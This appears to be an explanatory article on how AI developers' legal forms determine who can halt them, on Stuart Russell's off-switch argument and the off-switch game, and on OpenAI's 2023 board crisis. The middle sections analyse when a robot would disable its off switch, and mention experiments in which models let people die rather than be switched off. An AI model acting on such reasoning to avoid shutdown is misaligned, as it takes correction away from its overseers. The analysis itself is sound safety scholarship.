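# How the legal structure of AI developers affects who can oversee, correct or stop them

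## The legal means of stopping an AI developer

Private organisations build almost all of the most capable AI systems. Each has a charter (the founding document it files with a state), a board of directors, and usually stockholders with votes. These make up its legal form, which determines who can dismiss the people in charge, who can read the internal records and who can go to court. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI as public benefit corporations, and Google DeepMind and Meta as for-profit companies. Many American companies register in Delaware even if they operate elsewhere, so much of the subject depends on the wording of that state's code.

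By default, almost nobody outside an AI developer can legally stop it from training or releasing something dangerous. Under section 141 of Delaware's corporate statute, in the *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Stockholders can replace the board, but they have no general right to give it orders. Outsiders, meaning people who are not managers, employees or investors of the developer, usually cannot even replace the board. Regulators may have powers under separate statutes, which differ a great deal between Europe, the United States and China. Otherwise, an outsider's right to stop a developer mostly exists where a charter, contract or trust grants it, or where the developer is a charity.

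### Three things to stop

A halt power is a legal right to stop training, block a release or withdraw a running system. Someone who holds one of these rights may well lack the other two.

A right to block a release can be used only once the model exists. Blocking the release does not stop the developer's staff from working with the model internally, or thieves from trying to steal it. The right does protect the time between the end of training and the launch. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that getting the best model to market early has a clear economic advantage, while more testing after training gives more confidence that a launch is safe. A person with the right to block a release can insist on that testing.

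A right to stop a training run can be used before there is a finished model to steal or misuse. However, its holder has to act largely on forecasts, because the finished model cannot be tested yet. Stopping a run also does not affect models already on sale.

A right to withdraw a running system rests on the strongest evidence, because people have seen what the system does, but it comes at the worst time, after the system is already in use. Its value also depends on where the copies are. If customers reach the model through the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), an order to withdraw the model binds the developer but does not stop the copies that other people have downloaded to their own machines.

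A clause about "release" might or might not cover a preview for fifty customers or a model that only the developer's own engineers use.

### The legal forms

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but it may not distribute profit to the people who control it and must spend the money on the purpose in its charter. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, likens OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit to a contract with two states, in which the organisation committed itself to a mission in return for benefits such as tax exemption. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf. A nonprofit has no stockholders to vote out its directors, who often choose their own successors. This makes directors hard to dismiss, whether they are careful or careless.

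An ordinary corporation needs no mission, because the Delaware Code allows its charter to give its purpose as any lawful activity. Its directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act for the benefit of someone or something other than themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for the public, describes these as duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. The board does not have to release every profitable model, because Delaware judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, and a director can argue with some force that a catastrophe would be bad for stockholders too. An ordinary board is therefore generally free to stop, but no outsider can make it do so.

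The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a weaker remedy for this than its name suggests. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Delaware has allowed PBCs since August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of H2O's open library of legal casebooks. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The section does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board that gives revenue 95 per cent of the weight has not obviously broken it.

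The next subsection gives outsiders little means of enforcing the balancing rule. Directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so someone endangered by a reckless release has no claim under the rule. A director satisfies the duty to stockholders if the decision is "informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that very few decisions fail. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to follow the balancing rule, so a charter clause that shields directors from damages will normally still apply.

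Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of it. The board chooses the standards and makes the assessment. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an independent body check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

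Section 367 limits who may sue over the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need the lesser of 2 per cent and $2 million worth of shares, which is $2 million for any company worth more than $100 million. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2 per cent is $2 billion of stock, which only a handful of investors could hold. Once the company lists, $2 million is enough. A listing therefore allows many more shareholders to sue, though they face the same lenient standard in court.

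In TIME, Israel described the PBC form as "a flexibility, not a mandate". The form makes it harder for stockholders to sue a board that puts safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that puts profit ahead of safety. That seems the right reading of the statute, and it means a PBC charter does little about incautious directors.

A limited liability company, or LLC, has members instead of stockholders, and a private agreement sets most of the rules that a statute would set for a corporation. The Delaware Code (2026) allows that agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties. The law professor Carter Bishop notes in *Are Delaware LLC Members Status Fiduciaries Imbued With Loyalty?* that the agreement must keep only the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing. The form could therefore suit a very safe developer or a very unsafe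 one. The agreement might put a mission above profit, as the agreement for OpenAI's earlier profit-making arm did according to Frazier, or it might free the managers from loyalty to anybody. Outsiders cannot tell which it does unless they have read it.

Trustees can hold shares in an AI laboratory, though a trust is not a suitable way to run one. Normally a trust has a beneficiary, who can sue trustees for neglecting their duty. A purpose trust has a declared purpose and need not have a beneficiary, so Delaware law provides for an "enforcer" who can sue instead. The trust's terms can name the enforcer, and if they don't, the Court of Chancery (the state's business court) appoints one. Under the current text of section 3556, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, a person with only a general public interest in the purpose has no right to ask the court for an enforcer, and the trust's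 terms may give one chosen person the exclusive right to sue. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote the section in August 2025, and the new rules also cover older trusts. Whoever drafts such a trust to guard an AI developer's mission therefore largely decides who can sue the trustees.

Finally, any of the stock corporations can issue shares with unequal votes. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. In a case before the Delaware Courts, Fox Corporation had one class of stock with one vote per share and another with almost no votes. A supervoting share carries far more votes than its economic value would give it. A founder who owns 10 per cent of a company in shares with ten votes each has about 53 per cent of the votes if everyone else's shares have one vote each.

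### The levers

The most familiar legal means of stopping an AI developer is the power to choose its directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. But under the Delaware Code, a charter may give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. The class can be a single share held by a trust, which is roughly how Anthropic's trustees elect most of its board. The power to choose directors is slow and indirect, since the directors make the decisions and whoever chose them has to accept the results.

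A veto is a more direct way to stop a developer. The board normally runs the company, but the charter can give the board's powers to other people. On its face, this would let founders give an independent safety body the right to stop a training run without giving it a board seat. Section 122 of the Delaware Code also allows a company to make contracts with its stockholders despite the board's general authority, so an investor could bargain for a veto. The board can also delegate nearly all of its authority to a committee of directors, including the authority to block a release, but if it does so by resolution, it can presumably take that authority back with a later one.

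All of this depends on the charter, which can be amended. Only the board can propose an amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must then approve it, according to H2O. Some amendments also need the separate consent of a class of stock, under the Delaware Code. The board and the stockholders can therefore often remove a safety provision together, though neither can do so alone. PBC status used to be better protected. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, an early guide from the law firm Akin Gump, gives a two-thirds vote as the requirement for dropping it. The present PBC subchapter contains no such rule, so the ordinary majority applies. xAI, a Nevada company, ended its status as a benefit corporation by a charter amendment in May 2024 but still claimed that status in court in November 2024 and again in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

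Using any of these powers well requires knowing what is happening inside the company. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any stockholder inspect the company's books and records for a proper purpose, but these are limited to the charter, the bylaws, financial statements, minutes, papers that went to the board in connection with its actions, and a few other items. To get anything else, the stockholder must normally show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are essential. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, recounts how legislators narrowed the right in March 2025 after a run of broad demands. A stockholder in an AI developer can therefore ordinarily see a worrying test result only if somebody put it in front of the board. A director may examine any corporate record for a purpose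 reasonably related to the job, and the company has to prove the purpose improper, so one board seat gives better access to safety tests than a large block of shares.

A lawsuit requires standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Stockholders above the ownership threshold can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty, and an enforcer can sue to enforce a purpose trust. The attorney general has standing to sue over a charity, and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI raised the question of whether donors or founders do too.

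That leaves the attorney general, the one outside party with something close to an ongoing duty of oversight. Frazier argues that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account. He would prefer a federal charter for frontier laboratories, with a single authority such as Congress approving their structure. His main example somewhat weakens his argument, since OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after talks with two attorneys general. But attorneys general have this supervisory power only over charities. Against any other Delaware corporation, the attorney general has to use a much blunter power, which is to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023). H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes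 this as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes, and gives the example of the 2018 case against Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. A developer that breaks no law by training a risky model is unlikely to face it. Even if a case succeeded, receivers would wind up the company and would presumably have to sell any trained model along with its other assets.

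Stockholders can also dissolve a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* provisions, this normally requires a board resolution and a majority vote of the stockholders. Stockholders can dissolve the company without the board's approval only if all those entitled to vote consent in writing.

### Four questions

Since the same halt power can be strong in one company and empty in another, it helps to put the same questions to each case:

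1. Who holds the halt power, and does it cover training, release or a running system?
2. Who can remove the holder?
3. Who can compel the holder to use it?
4. Has anyone used it?

The second and third can conflict, because a holder whom nobody can remove can resist investors but is also free to do nothing. The fourth matters because a legal right may fail in practice. OpenAI's directors were entitled to dismiss their chief executive and did so in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

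Northlight is an invented developer, a Delaware public benefit corporation listed on the stock market and worth $50 billion. A trust holds a special share that elects three of the five directors. The board has passed a resolution that lets a safety committee of two directors block the release of any new model. Under the charter, holders of 80 per cent of the ordinary stock can cancel the trust's share. Halfway through a training run, an outside testing firm reports that the unfinished model already gives usable help with making a pathogen.

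The committee can halt the release, which is months away, but it cannot stop the run or withdraw the model that Northlight put on sale last year. Either step requires the votes of a majority of the board. The board could also dissolve the committee at any time. Only the trust can remove its three directors without cause, but enough stockholders acting together can remove the trust.

Hardly anyone can compel the committee to act. The trustees can replace directors, but this takes time and the new directors may disagree with them. A stockholder with $2 million of shares can sue over the balancing duty, but will probably lose if the committee members read the report, had no personal stake and reached a view that a sensible person could defend. The testing firm knows more about the danger than any of them but has no claim under the PBC statute, and there is no charity for the attorney general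 to supervise. The committee has never blocked anything, so nobody knows whether two directors would hold back a product worth billions.

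## Stuart Russell's argument about machines and companies that resist being switched off

The power to halt a machine or company is worth little if the target can disable that power first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, argues that advanced machines would have a reason to disable it, and that profit-seeking companies already behave in a similar way. He made this case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. He was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021).

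Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch the coffee. If somebody switches it off on the way, the coffee does not arrive. A robot that is good at planning will therefore tend to find plans that keep it running, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The problem comes from the fixed objective. Because the robot treats "fetch the coffee" as everything people want, it treats a person reaching for the switch as an obstacle, like a locked door.

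Russell's remedy is to remove the fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* he proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and which treat human behaviour as evidence about them. If someone reached for the off switch, such a machine would infer that the person had probably seen something wrong with its plan.

### The off-switch game

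*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, models this idea mathematically as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch; or it can switch itself off.

If the action goes ahead, it is worth some amount U to the human. If the robot ends up off, she gets 0. The robot's payoff is the same as hers because its goal is to benefit her, but it has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U.

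Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. These are the results on average:

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (+10) | If the action is bad (−20) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 4.6 |

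Deferring is the best choice because the accurate human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the robot gets the +10 and avoids the −20. Deferring is worth 6 on average, and the next best choice is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference Δ, which is 6 here. They prove that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof uses the same reasoning as a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

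Suppose instead that the robot is certain the action is worth +10. Acting yields 10, and so does deferring to the accurate human, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. Deferring to the human who errs 10 per cent of the time yields only 9, so the robot loses 1 by leaving its switch enabled. The paper proves more generally that a robot that is certain of U does best by deferring only if the human is perfectly rational. Since no human is, a robot that is certain has a reason to disable the switch.

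In this example, where the human errs one time in ten, the robot does better by acting than by deferring once it puts the probability of the good case above about 95 per cent, so it doesn't need to be certain. The better the human's judgement, the more confident the machine can be before it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it ought to do and the toddler would press an off switch at random, so it would be irresponsible to put one on the back seat.

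What the human's choice must do is track the value of the action. Someone who flips a coin would give the robot an average of −1 in the example above, worse than switching itself off. The paper's own model of human error is kinder than a flat 10 per cent. It assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, so a person who wrongly blocks the +10 action 12 per cent of the time would wrongly permit the −20 one less than 2 per cent of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U also follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

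Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U proceed, and E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which that probability increases with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in the human's choices, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty about U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human's overrides were unrelated to U.

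Making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want would make it useless, because it could not tell which of its possible actions was worth proposing. The paper finds that a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces that benefit more as the number of possible actions grows. There is therefore some trade-off between safety and usefulness, and it is greater for machines that face complicated choices.

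### Objections to the game

The bell curve and the error model are more convenient than realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that, for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This extends the original result without overturning it, but other objections are more serious.

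Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge one problem in the original paper and leave it, along with games that last more than one round, to future work. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. In the example, a perfect investigation would be worth 6 before its cost, against 4.6 for deferring to the fallible human, so the robot would prefer to investigate if the investigation cost less than 1.4.

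A related worry is called fully updated deference, after an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. A machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can from people. *The Off-Switch Game* gives a partial reply in a footnote, which says that a machine that knew exactly what people wanted could still lack some fact about the world that the human has, and would then still do well to let her decide. This answers the worry for a machine that has learned human preferences correctly, but not for one that has learned them wrongly and become confident.

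Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) examines CIRL, the family of models to which the game belongs. It shows that a programmer's mistake in the machine's starting assumptions can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the running example, a programmer who leaves out the possibility of −20 has built the certain robot, which disables its switch. The original paper advises designers to represent uncertainty accurately, which is sensible, but an off switch is most useful when the designers have got something wrong. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on a small component that engineers can verify, so that it works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

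The argument also depends on the human knowing enough to judge the action. If she can't tell the good case from the bad one, she always presses the switch, because acting is worth −2 on average. A robot that has seen that this is the good case then gets 10 by bypassing her and 0 by deferring, unless it can convince her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses games of this kind and finds that even a robot working for a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. This seems to be the most worrying objection in practice, since AI developers are trying to build machines that are better informed than their overseers.

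The game shows that a machine has a reason to accept shutdown if it aims at what people want, is uncertain in the right way about what that is, and has an overseer who knows enough to be worth listening to. It does not show that uncertainty alone makes machines safe. Companies do not build today's large language models to this design, so the theorem does not guarantee how those models will behave.

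### Companies as machines

*The Off-Switch Game* itself likens a company to the human rather than to the machine. The robot is like an employee, except that it has no interests apart from the human's.

Russell's better-known comparison treats the company as the machine. He argued in an interview with the NZ Herald that shareholder capitalism has a bad objective, because society has told corporations to maximise returns and ignore everything else people care about, such as the environment. His example is the fossil fuel industry, which he described as "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine". He said it pursued a fixed objective of profit and outwitted the rest of humanity in doing so. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he said in the lectures that blaming the corporations is silly,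 because "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

The example also applies to companies, with one change. Suppose a firm earns 10 from releasing a product whether the release turns out well or badly, because in the bad case the harm falls on other people. A regulator offers to check the product and would block it in the bad case. If the firm resists, it earns 10 for certain. If it accepts, it earns 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6. Resisting is worth 4 more to the firm, so it would pay up to 4 for lawyers and lobbyists.

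Liability can remove the firm's reason to resist. If the firm must pay an amount L whenever the bad case happens, resisting is worth 10 − 0.4L. Once L exceeds 10, that is less than the 6 the firm gets by accepting a check. The bad case had a total value of −20 in the original game, so if the firm gains 10 from it, other people must lose 30. Making the firm pay the full 30 lowers the value of resisting to −2, which is what the robot got by acting at once. Under full liability, the firm therefore has the same payoffs as the robot and the same reason to accept a check.

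Liability deters the firm only if it can pay the damages, however. If the firm can pay no more than 8 before it goes bankrupt, resisting still yields 6.8, so it resists. Courts also have to find the firm liable. If they impose the full 30 in only one bad case out of four, the expected payment is 7.5, which is also too little to deter it. Liability therefore works worst for the AI accidents that people worry about most, where the harm could exceed anything a developer owns or where no one may be left to sue.

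The example also shows a limit of the comparison, because Russell's remedy for machines, uncertainty about the objective, does not work for a firm. The firm may be unsure whether the release is dangerous, but it earns 10 either way, so the answer doesn't affect its choice. Uncertainty makes the robot defer only because the robot already aims to maximize the human's payoff. A firm has to get a reason to consider other people's losses from liability, from an owner with a mission, or from directors who choose to weigh the harm. A public benefit corporation's balancing rule provides only a weak reason, since the people who would suffer the harm of 30 cannot enforce it.

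The analogy also makes a company's objective sound more fixed than it is. An ordinary board is generally free to hold back a profitable product, and much of the pressure to maximise profit comes from investors, competitors and executives' own pay. The fossil fuel industry consists of many rival firms, some owned by governments, selling something billions of people wanted to buy. They fought off a good deal of regulation, but doing so doesn't require anything like a single superintelligent mind.

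Unlike the coffee robot, a company is also made up of people who can refuse to go along with its plans. An engineer can decline to start a training run, a director can vote against a release, and an employee can take a test result to a regulator. But people can also refuse to cooperate with an overseer. When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

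Legislators can also rewrite a company's objective, as Delaware did when it created the public benefit corporation. This makes a company easier to correct than a machine that has already disabled its switch, but the advantage is limited because companies take part in the rewriting. In the example, the firm could use its 4 to change the regulator's powers as easily as to fight the regulator in court.

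Finally, the overseer may be wrong or may be on the firm's side. A regulator who errs 10 per cent of the time in either direction still leaves society as a whole with 4.6, compared with −2 if there is no regulator. A captured regulator, who serves the industry and approves everything, leaves society with the same −2 and the firm with its full 10. The firm has no reason to resist that regulator and some reason to welcome one, because it then appears to be supervised. A developer's willingness to accept oversight is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the overseer sometimes stops something.

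The comparison still holds as a claim about incentives. Anyone who profits from an action without paying for the harm it causes has a reason to weaken whoever could prevent it. This is ordinary economics, and the NZ Herald article goes on to discuss carbon taxes, the standard economic tool for making polluters pay. Russell adds that the same reasoning applies to both the machine and its maker, so a machine with an incentive to avoid shutdown may belong to a company with the same incentive.

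### Russell's proposals and his testimony

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell called for a mandatory kill switch, so that shutdown would not depend on developers' goodwill. The switch would have to operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also proposed red lines that no AI system may cross, whatever its purpose. He said algorithms should never decide to kill people, and regulators should force a developer to recall a system that helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed real individuals. He said the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was no excuse for developers.

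These proposals are more about withdrawing running systems than halting training, although a strict enough red line would also deter a developer from releasing a system that might cross it. They fit the argument about companies well, because the duty would come from outside the firm and would not depend on its own estimate of the harm. They fit the argument about machines less well. A kill switch triggered by a system copying itself has to work against a system that is already doing something its operators did not want, and it cannot reach copies on computers the developer doesn't control.

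In a December 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said that people would accept a risk of extinction from AI closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable with the background risk from asteroids. By that standard, a risk of 1 per cent a year would be a million times too high. He conceded that the actual risk is very difficult to estimate, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

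In the same deposition, Russell said there was evidence that AI systems would let people die rather than have someone switch them off. PC Gamer suggests that he was referring to, among other things, Anthropic experiments in which models made that choice. The experiments used invented scenarios that put the models under heavy pressure, so they show that the behaviour can occur but provide little evidence of how often it would. Russell also described the systems as considering their own existence more important than that of humans, which goes further than his theory needs, because the coffee robot resists shutdown without valuing its own existence.

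He gave the deposition as an expert witness for Elon Musk in *Musk v. Altman*, a suit over OpenAI's charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI had filed a motion to keep him out of the case. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the motion called him a "prominent AI doomer", and points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell.

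In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Russell to tell the jury that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without more progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite those risks. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

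OpenAI had objected to the probabilities of extinction in Russell's report. At a hearing in March, its lawyer attributed to Russell an estimate of 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported, but Musk's side confirmed to the court that Russell did not adopt as his own the figures he cited. At trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the court's order barred only the numbers. The order's criticism of Russell's opinion for relying on those numbers gave this reading some support, but the judge disagreed and barred any mention of catastrophe or extinction, according to Piedmont Exedra. She said the trial was about breach of charitable trust, not AI safety.

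Russell testified on 4 May 2026, at a rate of $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He told the jury that how to make AI systems safe was "an unsolved scientific problem". He said that a handful of companies that moved first on AGI might come to control most of the world's economic activity, and that stakes that large could make safety secondary, with each company feeling that it had to stay in the race. His testimony covered the part of his argument about companies, but not resistance to being switched off. He gave no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, so his evidence could not establish that the company had given way to the pressure he described.

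On cross-examination, a lawyer suggested that Musk's company Tesla was also trying to develop AGI, and asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk. Russell said he did not know whether Tesla was doing so, but that the same incentives would apply if it was, Local News Matters reported. A charity controlled OpenAI, while Tesla is an ordinary listed corporation, but on Russell's account the race to develop AGI pushes both in the same direction.

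## OpenAI in 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive

Russell's argument is about companies that resist outside overseers. OpenAI's overseer was part of its own structure, a charity whose board controlled the whole business and had no duty to make a profit. On Friday 17 November 2023, that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

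### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could own stakes with limited returns. The cap was 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later rounds. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion.

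The cap was meant to change behaviour as well as divide the money. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says it would remove the incentive to chase unlimited value at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. A cap this high can't do much to remove that incentive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. Microsoft's multiple may have been lower, but until investors reach their cap, they gain from each extra dollar of profit much as ordinary stockholders do.

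*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the chain of companies through which the charity exercised control. The nonprofit owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the limited partnership OpenAI LP as its general partner and managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. The profit-making side had no board of its own, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* notes, so the nonprofit's directors were responsible for the whole organisation.

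Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put the mission before their returns. The paperwork carried a warning, in a purple box at the top, that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to. The operating agreement of the subsidiary Microsoft invested in advised treating an investment "in the spirit of a donation". These agreements ranked the mission above profit, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain, an open letter about OpenAI's later restructuring, treats the duty to put the mission first as one of the main safeguards at stake. The structure lasted until October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

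In its Charter, a statement of principles adopted in 2018, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise was meant to keep the last stage of AGI development from becoming a race with no time for safety precautions.

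### What the board could do, and who could make it

The board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive. It could also direct the business through the general partner, so it could legally stop a training run, block a release or withdraw a running model. It did not need investors' consent for any of these decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

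No investor or outsider could vote the directors out. State officials were best placed to make them act. Aprill and colleagues explain that Delaware's attorney general could sue if directors neglected their duties to the charity, and that California's might be able to protect charitable assets held there. A Delaware court could also authorise a private party to sue, though it would rarely do so. Donors had no right to sue under Delaware law, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The federal tax authorities would care whether OpenAI served a valid charitable purpose, but would care little whether it was the original one.

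None of this could reliably force the board to halt anything. An attorney general would have had to persuade a court that releasing a particular model violated the nonprofit's stated purpose of funding and distributing AI technology that would benefit the public. Directors who had considered the risks in good faith would have had a strong defence.

The Charter's promise was weaker still. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave the rival project no right to demand help. OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious and close enough to success. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way.

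### Five days in November

The board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent. They were not a majority, so they could not dismiss Altman unless one of the insiders voted with them.

In testimony from October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had sent the three independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

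On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chairman. Their public statement said Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, which hindered its ability to do its job, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day.

By Saturday a planned sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. Outside investors began to pull out, and some considered marking their stakes down to zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

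On Sunday the two sides negotiated over Altman's return, with Microsoft in a central role, but the talks stalled over the board's future. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. About 95 per cent of the roughly 770 staff eventually signed it. Microsoft had assured all staff that it would have jobs for them. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal.

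On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat on what became a three-member board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024 under antitrust scrutiny. The share sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

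At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that these included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman said he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people.

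### The reasons for the dismissal

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It concluded that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. According to the summary, the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

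Former directors gave more detail under oath in 2026. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). She also testified that the board learned from social media that the company had launched ChatGPT (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) attributes the quoted phrase to a former director who voted for the dismissal.

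Murati, who was not a director, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

The ChatGPT testimony is the most directly relevant to the board's legal powers, because a board that learns of a release from social media has no chance to block it. Toner had said in 2023 that the decision concerned the directors' ability to supervise the company, and that they were not trying to slow OpenAI down. That fits the law firm's finding about product safety, but the dispute is still relevant to safety, since directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge when to intervene.

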